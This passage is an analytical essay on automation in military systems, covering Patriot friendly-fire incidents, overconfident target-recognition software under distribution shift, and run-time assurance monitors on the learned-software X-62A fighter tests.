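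An army that automates therefore needs better-trained operators. After 1991, the US Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Its inquiry into the 2003 shootings criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. Routine personnel moves also took soldiers out of the job before they had mastered it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with somebody at the controls.

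The culture of trust was more damaging because the software's weakness was already known. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and training and procedures did not reflect the warnings. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could. When it later tested upgraded software meant to correct the failings of 2003, similar mistakes were still too frequent.

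The study *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases to show how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. This fits Hawley's complaint that the Pentagon finalizes requirements early and leaves most testing until the design is nearly complete.

Hawley is well informed but hardly neutral, since he had warned the Army about automation in a 1992 paper. There was also no comparison group in the 2003 war of crews operating by hand under the same conditions. Laboratory experiments on over-reliance test his claim more directly.

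Human judgment at the point of firing does not reliably prevent such mistakes either. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that the suspected shooter was a piloted fighter.

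Supervisors also do not always intervene when they have the chance. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a voice on the radio calling "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order.

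### If the classifier had been learned

The British board could identify a specific defect in Patriot's software. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and programmers should have based them on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Someone could have found this before the war by comparing the criteria with the speeds and heights published for aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem, which were the ones the Tornado followed. Apparently nobody did, and readable rules help prevent such errors only if someone checks them.

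If the Patriot had used a learned classifier, investigators would have had no written criterion to find. They could still have replayed the recorded track, changed the speed or angle of descent a little at a time, and seen when the label changed. That would have shown them how the classifier treats descents like this one, but not which other ordinary flights it would mistake for missiles.

A learned classifier would also be harder to repair. An engineer who narrows a written limit can work out which tracks the change affects. Retraining the classifier on more Tornado descents would change weights that also affect how it classifies other tracks, so testers would have to repeat their earlier tests.

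Supervisors would have a similar problem. After 2003, instructors taught Patriot crews to query the system about its classifications, which is easier when the answer is a list of conditions. According to Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, it is no longer always clear why a system that combines sensor data labels something a tank, or how confident it is. US Army researchers are already working on this problem.

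A learned classifier might still have saved the Tornado. If engineers had trained it on recordings of coalition flights and of the missiles Iraq had, it could have told them apart better than a generic list did. It might also have made fewer mistakes overall, but that would not have made it easier to supervise. Hawley observes that long periods of successful operation make operators complacent. The crew would also have had less practice at spotting errors, and those errors would have been harder to anticipate.

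### When there is no time to ask

Hawley accepts the strongest argument for automatic fire, which is that a crew may face many ballistic missiles at once and may be overwhelmed if it insists on approving every step. He considers both too little and too much trust in the software to be errors.

After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own specific approval for each launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, but if it had, this caution could have led to far more deaths than the three caused by the friendly-fire shootings.

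One intermediate option is to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else. This would have helped the Tornado's crew if an operator had used the approval step to question the symbol. If Hawley's account is right, it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles when a false missile track appeared.

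Geographic limits do not depend on the software being right. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and the British board noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. But corridors help only if pilots can reach them and Patriot crews know where they are. An enemy who discovers a corridor can also use it.

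The Army responded by making it the default to hold fire. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. However, it delays firing in a real attack and gives little protection if operators consent whenever the missile symbol appears. Design studies examine how displays can help prevent such automatic consent.

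### What the successor systems do

The US Army is now connecting Patriot to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that joins radars, launchers and command posts. In The Drive's *Here's What The Army's Long-Awaited Super Air Defense Network Can Actually Do*, an executive at Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, traces the project to earlier friendly-fire losses. A traditional Patriot battery relies on its own radar, which watches one sector of the sky, and fires only its own launchers. With IBCS, every connected radar feeds the whole network, and a crew can use any connected launcher. On 18 November 2026, a battery in South Korea became the first operational American Patriot unit certified on IBCS, according to Portal Obronny's *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army*.

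IBCS therefore addresses the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado, but it leaves open how much the crew should decide. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, writes that its targeting data can support either "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". Williams is a technical director in the office that manages the programme, and his account includes no test results on friendly fire. A shared picture can also spread a false track to every screen, although comparing data from different kinds of radar should help to expose it.

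The Pentagon is looking for AI software that would turn satellite, radar and intelligence data into alerts about missile and space threats. Defense News' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the software should deliver each alert with a confidence score within five seconds, and preferably within two. The alerts are meant to support people in the loop, people on the loop or fully automated responses.

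Such a score could mislead a crew badly if developers ignored how rare real missiles are. Suppose a learned classifier gives a track a 0.95 chance of being a missile, and its developers calibrated the score on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft. That score is then 19 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. In a sky with 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, the odds that the track is a missile are only 19 to 4,000, or about one chance in 200.

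## An Air Force target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In December 2021, a US Air Force general described a test of an experimental target-recognition program that was right about a quarter of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence in its answers. The program had performed well until its input changed. Those figures are five years old and don't show how current detectors perform, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured the same kind of failure in newer software.

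### The test

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the Air Force staff. In the first round, the targeting program analysed readings from a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. In the second, it analysed readings from a different sensor that searched for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent".

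The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence, not an accuracy the Air Force had measured. Simpson didn't give the program's accuracy under the original conditions, the number of images, or how many of the errors were missed missiles and how many were false alarms. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account how much the angle alone mattered.

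Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That explains the low accuracy better than it explains the high confidence. The confidence worried him more, because a user who sees "90 per cent" has no reason to look again.

### What a recogniser learns

Training fits a classifier to a particular mix of objects, backgrounds, sensors and angles. If x is a sensor reading and y its correct label, the training examples follow a distribution p_train(x, y) and the readings in the field follow p_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ. Sometimes only the appearance of objects changes. For example, a missile seen from a new angle, such as from above, produces different pixels but has the same label. The proportions of objects can also change, as when a classifier trained on a test range full of missile launchers has to search a province that contains very few.

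A new angle can reduce accuracy so much because training rewards any pattern that separates the labels, even one visible only from certain angles. According to *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), models trained on ground-level photographs recognise cars partly by their wheels, which are hidden from directly above. The Air Force program may likewise have relied on the side of the missile, but the Air Force has published nothing that would confirm or rule this out. The overhead view is not harder in itself. In *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), detectors trained on drone images did better looking straight down than at 30 degrees, probably because fewer objects hid one another.

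The pattern a network learns may not even belong to the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. The network identified 99 per cent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still scored 73 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With the vehicle alone, accuracy was 98.5 per cent, so the network did not need the background, but ordinary training does nothing to stop it from using the background.

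Rule-based recognisers can also fail at a new angle. But if one compares each image with stored templates, an engineer can look up which angles the templates cover.

### Why the confidence stays high

A classifier's score depends only on the differences between its raw numbers. With two labels, "missile" and "background", and a difference of d between them, the softmax function gives "missile" a score of

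1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 2.2 produces a score of 0.90. The formula does not measure how much the new image differs from the training images, so if a bright strip in an overhead view pushes the "missile" number 2.2 above the other, the score is 0.90 whatever the strip is. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) adds that a shift away from the training data mostly alters fine image detail, which networks tend to use as a shortcut, so they may classify a vehicle by image noise instead of its shape.

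Calibration, the match between scores and how often they are right, requires that for every score p

Pr(correct | score = p) = p

To measure the departure from this ideal, engineers sort N predictions into groups by score. For each group S_b, they compare the average score, conf, with the share of correct answers, acc. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) · |acc(S_b) − conf(S_b)|

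If the Air Force program's scores averaged 0.90 and 25 per cent of its answers were right, its calibration error was at least 0.65. A program that was right 25 per cent of the time and always reported a confidence of 0.25 would have a calibration error of zero. It would be a poor recogniser, but its operator would know to check every label.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured this for 16 image networks on four sets of satellite and aerial scenes. On clean images, the average accuracy was 0.84 and the calibration error was under 0.04. When they added simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 0.34 at a medium setting and 0.15 at the heaviest, with calibration errors between 0.32 and 0.82. The heaviest cloud covered the whole image, so low accuracy was expected, but the confidence scores should have fallen with it, and for nearly every network they did not fall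 enough. Simulated sensor noise did more harm than cloud, and motion blur did much less.

Two common fixes, temperature scaling and averaging five classifiers, failed to counteract the overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, which in this case was chosen on clean images. A more complex statistical method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

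This bears on a US Army War College proposal, made by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, more than analysts could re-inspect one by one. They suggest letting high-confidence detections skip the inspection queue when the commander accepts the risk, while a person still authorises every strike. Delay matters because a mobile launcher may leave while its picture waits in the queue. But their scheme treats the classifier's confidence score as the probability that it is right. They acknowledge that a classifier trained on summer images may fail on half-hidden targets in winter. After such a change, wrong detections may still score high and skip the queue. Lehmann and colleagues found that setting aside the least confident answers does not remove errors made with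 high confidence.

### What rare targets do to an alert

Even a calibrated, accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when its targets are rare. Suppose that a drone survey covers 10,000 objects, of which 50 are missile launchers. The detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. On average it raises 47.5 correct alerts and 199 false ones, so only about 19 per cent of its alerts are right. In general, if π is the share of launchers, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate,

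share of alerts that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Now suppose that the weather or the angle changes, detection drops to 60 per cent and false alarms rise to 5 per cent.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, out of 50 | 47.5 | 30 |
| False alerts | 199 | 497.5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 19% | 5.7% |
| The same share if half of all objects were launchers | 98% | 92% |

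The last row shows how a test can mislead. Testers like to include many launchers, because those are the targets they want to learn about. On a test set that was half launchers, the detector's performance would seem to have dropped from excellent to good.

A detector whose alerts are wrong four times out of five may still be useful to an analyst. It cuts the number of objects to check from 10,000 to about 247. At a minute each, that takes about four hours instead of a week of day and night shifts. If the same detector were connected to a weapon, it would direct four shots in five at something other than a launcher. After the change, the analyst would have nearly nine hours of work and would never see 20 of the launchers.

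### How current detectors hold up

Shaya's angle experiment comes closest to the Air Force test, and it changed only the angle. It used ATRNet-STAR, a set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same, because each angle then had fewer images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) gives a physical reason for the drop in accuracy: even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect the radar most strongly.

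Another of Shaya's experiments imitated an incomplete reference library. The network received images at the new angle for 30 of the vehicle types but not for the other ten. At a gap of 45 degrees, its accuracy on those ten was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at the new angle. The network had no "unknown" option and labelled nearly 90 per cent of the pictures as one of the 30 well-covered types, apparently because it had learned to associate the new angle with them. An army whose library covers enemy launchers from every side but local farm machinery from only one could therefore expect its recogniser to label some of the machinery as launchers. Users would have little warning, because the network still identified 69 per cent of the well-covered vehicles correctly.

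New surroundings lowered scores as much as a new angle did. Networks trained on simple scenes scored 97 per cent on those scenes but 23 per cent among factories, city streets and woods. Removing the background raised the score to 31 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) tested seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, on infrared footage of small drones. The version that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 per cent of them, and 37 per cent of its alerts were false. Another version had only 3 per cent false alerts but missed 54 per cent of the drones. These figures are for single frames, and a system that follows a drone through many frames could recover some of the missed detections. When detectors trained on other data were tested on the same footage, the share of false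 alerts rose to as much as 76 per cent.

Some of the causes were physical. The miss rate rose from 38 to 65 per cent when a drone was about as warm as its surroundings. Other causes had nothing to do with drones. The detector marked letters of the camera's on-screen text as drones, and after what looked like an automatic contrast adjustment, it lost a drone that was still plainly visible.

General-purpose models have the same weakness in a milder form. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on questions about new drone photographs. It breaks down the results of 12 by camera angle, and all 12 scored lower when the camera pointed straight down than when it was at 30 degrees. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, lost about 12 points out of 100 across eight tasks. Every model scored below 27 at naming the make and model of a car, though telling a missile launcher from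 a lorry should be easier.

Bad light can stop a detector from finding anyone. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added simulated smoke, rain, dust and darkness to aerial photographs of people in open country. They are at a high school, and have published their code and all their results. On one of the two image sets, heavy rain made three detectors miss at most 11 per cent of the people they had found before. Cutting the light to about a twentieth, a dim dusk, made them miss everyone on both sets. On 300 real night photographs, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Visibility to the eye was a poor guide to what the detectors could find. When smoke and dust reduced contrast equally, one detector found 39 per cent of people in the smoke and 6 per cent in the dust.

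An empty frame looks the same whether the ground is clear or the detector has missed a target, so a person who reviews alerts can correct the miss only by searching the original images.

### Decoys, deception and sensors that fail together

An enemy, unlike the weather, can react to the detector, most simply by hiding. According to Air Force Times, a Ukrainian weapon maker considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". An enemy can also use decoys. If the survey above included 200 dummy launchers as well, and the detector flagged them as often as real ones, it would raise 190 more false alerts, and the share of alerts that are correct would fall from 19 to 11 per cent. More training pictures of launchers would not help, because the decoys are made to look like the launchers in those pictures.

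An enemy can also attack the software itself. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warned that armed forces may adapt commercial or academic models that anyone can download. Adapting a model changes only a small part of the network, so an enemy who studies the public version may find weaknesses that remain in the military one. They recommended running several different models, because if everyone uses the one "best" model, it becomes a single point of failure.

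Combining sensors greatly reduces false alerts if their mistakes are independent, but helps less if they share mistakes. If a second sensor with the same error rates but independent mistakes had to confirm each alert in the original survey, it would confirm 45 of the 47.5 real launchers and only 4 of the 199 false alerts, so 92 per cent of the remaining alerts would be right. That share would fall to 31 per cent if the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, and would stay at the original 19 per cent if it repeated all the first one's hits and mistakes. The two Patriot batteries that reportedly mistook the same F/A-18 for a missile were close to that last case.

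Sensors of different kinds can fail together too. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light overexposes a self-driving car's camera and saturates its lidar, a laser scanner, at the same time, and that safety violations then become much more frequent. Other faults arise when the sensors' readings are combined. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed frames, and sensors that have moved out of alignment while each seems to work properly on its own.

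Image alignment matters most for small, distant targets. Raghavan, Rao and Sethu Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, studied paired visible and infrared images of drones and birds. They estimated statistically, without using a trained detector, that the two kinds of image together separated drones from birds much better than either alone. But in 16 per cent of the pairs they measured, the images were misaligned by more than the target's width, so software that overlaid them could combine a drone in one image with empty sky in the other.

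Engineers can limit how much performance drops when sensor data is poor. In *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), sensor failures and misalignment lowered leading systems' scores on a scene-labelling task by 5 to 16 percentage points. A system that estimated each sensor's reliability and gave less weight to unreliable ones lost only 1.2 points when a sensor failed.

### Will better data and newer models solve it?

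Simpson's diagnosis implies that the remedy is to supply the right data, and there is good evidence for this. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research institute TNO used image generators to turn colour drone photographs into artificial infrared ones. Adding these to the training data raised a vehicle detector's score on two unfamiliar sets of real infrared images from 50.8 to 60.1 and from 25.6 to 38.4 out of 100. Real infrared images from the same places still gave better results.

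Generated images can also help engineers decide which real images to collect. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the US Army Research Laboratory, tested detectors on 5,453 artificial aerial scenes and found that they repeatedly performed poorly on cities and industrial areas. Adding about 2,000 real images of a type of scene the detectors handled poorly improved detection by up to 13 per cent.

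The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that recent classifiers of everyday photographs tend to be underconfident on familiar images, and that their calibration improves or holds steady as the images get worse. That is progress on the fault that worried Simpson. The advantage was less clear on medical images, though, and in the aerial study by Lehmann and colleagues almost every network became overconfident. Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Similarly, Shaya found that a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied more on the background than one pretrained on photographs. In the infrared study, the choice of training data affected scores far more than the choice of model.

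The objection is therefore largely right about changes that engineers can foresee. They can photograph their own vehicles from every angle, in snow and at dusk, and retest the detector. Enemy equipment is harder to photograph this thoroughly. As Defense One points out, armed forces may have many images of one type, such as overhead views, and very few of any other. Pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are also harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

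To show with 95 per cent confidence that a false-alarm rate is below *a*, testers need about 3/*a* independent objects with no false alarms, because the chance of seeing none in *n* objects, (1 − *a*)ⁿ, falls to 0.05 when *n* is roughly 3/*a*. A rate of one in 1,000 would make about 83 per cent of the alerts in the launcher survey correct, but showing it would take about 3,000 objects. A hundred frames of the same lorry do not count as a hundred objects. The result also holds only for conditions like those of the test, which an enemy has reason to change.

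Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Perspecta told Breaking Defense that in a war "we're almost certain to see weird things we've never seen before". Accuracy also becomes difficult to measure once fighting starts, because a strike may destroy the evidence of what the target was, and nobody keeps a list of the launchers that the detector missed.

Some changes can be detected from data the system already has. Engineers know the angle of every radar image, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate type of vehicle, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule doesn't require a better network. No such measurement exists for a new kind of decoy when it first appears. Design studies have examined other systems that decline to classify.

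## Fighter aircraft flown by learned software: the X-62A tests

Image-recognition software can pass an unfamiliar image to an analyst, but software that flies a fighter has to keep issuing commands. In December 2022, American engineers first let learned software fly a full-size fighter, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Safety pilots were aboard, and an older rule-based system kept the aircraft within its limits. The flights are good evidence that engineers can keep unproven software within physical limits, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave with a weapon.

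The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. ACE used dogfighting, combat between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem. SoarTech, one of the contractors, describes a division of labour in which the human has the high-level role. AFCEA's *DARPA Partners With Cubic Defense in Air Combat Evolution Program* lists engagement strategy and target selection among the higher-level functions.

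### How the software learned to fly

In reinforcement learning, the software produces its own examples by trial and error instead of learning from labelled pictures. At each step a simulator supplies the state of the fight, such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft. The software chooses an action, such as a roll to the left, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its weights to increase the expected total

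E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number just below one, makes later rewards count for slightly less. A simple scheme might give one point for a kill and take away ten for hitting the ground.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the ACE software learned from "billions" of simulations rather than from pilots' reports of past engagements. It consistently beat human pilots in the simulator. But the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so engineers added such rules before the software flew a real jet.

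Shield AI, one of the developers, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots on early flights also found its software closing in for gunshots too aggressively. The pilots recommended a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers built it into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

### Twenty-one flights and no takeovers

The first campaign ran from 1 to 16 December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights, which ACE shared with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme on combat beyond visual range. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes. The opponents were simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), ACE's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said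 the flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose encounters. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second. The Air Force and DARPA have kept the results of the dogfights secret.

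Kohler reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The Defense Department, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), says the flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, though Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that engineers retrained the software daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight.

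During the dogfights, safety pilots never used the switch that disengages the software, according to Kohler. Hefron said that pilots never had to take control in the run-up either. This record is good but covers only 21 flights. Even if all of them had used identical software, zero takeovers would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true takeover rate of up to 13 per cent of flights. The software in fact kept changing, so the early flights are weaker evidence about the last version.

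The X-62A can end the software's control automatically, without a pilot using a switch. Its system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current explains that when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The Air Force and DARPA announcements do not give the number of trips. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that DARPA maintained in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, while Shield AI describes its aim as "near-zero safety violations". Its criteria for breaking off a fight included an altitude below 10,000 feet or less than 1,000 feet of separation.

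Engineers did not change the safety trips when they installed the learned software. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that each test therefore carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying. The team could also change so much software between flights because the case for the aircraft's safety rested on the unchanged trips.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A monitor checks whether the current command is leading the aircraft out of safe conditions and, if so, hands control to a simpler, already proven controller. The monitor does not need to interpret the learned software's weights, because it uses only the aircraft's state and a model of how the aircraft flies.

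Let x be the state of the aircraft, including its position, speed and attitude, and let h(x) be its margin from a limit. For a floor of 10,000 feet, h(x) is the altitude minus 10,000. Checking h(x) alone would be too late, because an aircraft diving steeply through 10,100 feet is still above the floor but cannot stay there. The monitor instead predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over now, and finds the smallest margin along that path:

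m(x) = min h(φ(θ, x)), for all θ from 0 to T

Here φ(θ, x) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and T is the length of the prediction. The manoeuvre must also end in a condition that the backup controller can maintain, such as level flight. The switching rule is then

command = learned command, if m(x) > ε

command = backup command, if m(x) ≤ ε

The small reserve ε allows for the time between checks and for errors in the model.

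Suppose the learned software is diving at 600 feet per second towards a floor of 10,000 feet. The backup manoeuvre takes one second to roll the wings level, then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of four g. The aircraft loses 600 feet during the roll and about 1,400 during the pull-up, or about 2,000 in total. At 14,000 feet the learned software may keep control, because the backup would level off about 2,000 feet above the floor, but the backup must take over just above 12,000. At half the rate of descent the backup needs only about 650 feet, so the software could fly much closer to the floor.

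An abrupt switch can ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a slight correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A that blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × original command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is zero well inside the safe set and rises towards one near its edge. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and horizontal position, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human was flying, so these flights did not test the monitor in combination with learned software. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested that combination in simulation. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning held a simulated X-62A on course towards another aircraft, and the monitor made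 the X-62A swerve.

### What the monitor can and cannot guarantee

The mathematical guarantee holds if the model of the aircraft is accurate, the sensors report its state correctly and the backup manoeuvre works. An altitude floor meets these conditions fairly easily, because the ground does not move. Separation is harder to guarantee, since the monitor also needs the other aircraft's position and an assumption about where it may turn. Two jets 2,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour would breach a 1,000-foot limit in less than 0.6 seconds.

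At that speed, an automatic backup may protect people better than a human one. Singletary and colleagues note that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard manoeuvres can make pilots lose consciousness. The F-16's existing collision-avoidance system takes control from a pilot who fails to avoid a crash, and it has saved several lives. For this narrow task, requiring human approval would defeat the purpose, since the pilot may be unconscious.

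Frank Kendall, who was Secretary of the Air Force during the tests, extended the argument from speed to all combat. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said in December 2023, according to DefenseScoop. He compared the few tenths of a second that the best pilot needs to react with the microsecond that software needs. The aircraft takes far longer than a microsecond to respond, but at 1,200 miles per hour it travels more than 500 feet in the three-tenths of a second a pilot might take to react. This is a strong reason to let software steer in a dogfight, but a weaker reason to let it choose whom to fight, because a pilot can often decide that before the aircraft meet.

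A monitor of altitude and separation cannot check that choice. The ACE team trained and tested its software on some rules for weapons, including engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, which are largely matters of geometry. An airliner in an engagement zone, with nothing between it and the fighter, would satisfy both rules. Like Arkin's ethical governor, the monitor could rule it out as a target only with a reliable identification.

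The monitor also provides no check on whether a manoeuvre is wise. A turn may stay within every limit and still lead the fight towards a friendly formation. A limit that is sensible in training may also be wrong in war, when diving through 10,000 feet could be the only way to escape a missile. Lockheed Martin has since tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, and the company says its engineers tested updates within hours (quoted in The Aviationist, 2026).

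The ACE flights also took place under favourable conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had not yet faced real sensor data, contested surroundings or uncooperative opponents. In April 2024 the Test Pilot School's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, told Breaking Defense that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. A safety pilot and a trusted set of safety trips had made the experiment acceptable without certification.

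### Measuring a pilot's trust

ACE was meant to free pilots to manage a wider battle while software flew their aircraft. Pilots therefore had to trust the software enough not to watch it constantly, while still checking it often enough to catch its mistakes, so DARPA paid for research on trust as well as flying. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets with cockpit sensors that measured the pilots' physiological responses. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held a further trial in simulators.

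In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), nine pilots performed a mission-management task in live flight while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their gaze between the agent and their own task, and how hard they were working. These measures were consistent with the pilots' answers to questionnaires about trust. They did not show whether a pilot's trust was deserved, which the researchers left for later work.

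To judge whether a pilot's trust in the software is well placed, researchers need to know how well the software and the pilot each perform. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation on SoarTech's work, uses three probabilities: the software's chance of success (A), the pilot's chance when flying by hand (M), and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance (T).

over-trust: T > M > A

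under-trust: T < M < A

If a pilot would win 70 per cent of fights by hand and the software would win 60 per cent, a pilot who believes the software would win 80 per cent will wrongly leave it in control. If the software would win 95 per cent, the pilot's estimate of 80 per cent is too low but still leads to the right choice, so the definition does not count it as a fault.

The difficult quantity is A. Taylor's team displayed an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds on a pilot's head-mounted display, but found it hard to compute reliably. Pilots found it useful to have a simpler indicator of whether they were on the offensive or defensive. On the X-62A, the software could also be retrained from one day to the next, so what a pilot had learned to expect might no longer hold.

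Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guides pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres. Pilots using it performed their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. Because the autonomy was simulated, the higher trust is not evidence that learned software is trustworthy. The improvement in performance is more useful, because higher trust without it may only mean that pilots have stopped checking the autonomy.

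### Crews and robots on the ground

Army researchers have studied the same problem in armoured vehicles, where they hope fewer soldiers can control more machines. The U.S. Army's *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020) describes displays that show crews what a robotic vehicle is doing and why, with sound and touch signals about its state. The Army Research Laboratory tested the displays with soldiers and passed the more mature ones to a vehicle project, but the Army's account gives no results.

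Earlier simulations at the laboratory give some guidance. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, review experiments in which operators supervised a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles while watching for threats around their own vehicle. A software agent suggested route changes. Short explanations of its reasons made operators less likely to rely on it wrongly, but superfluous information worsened their performance.

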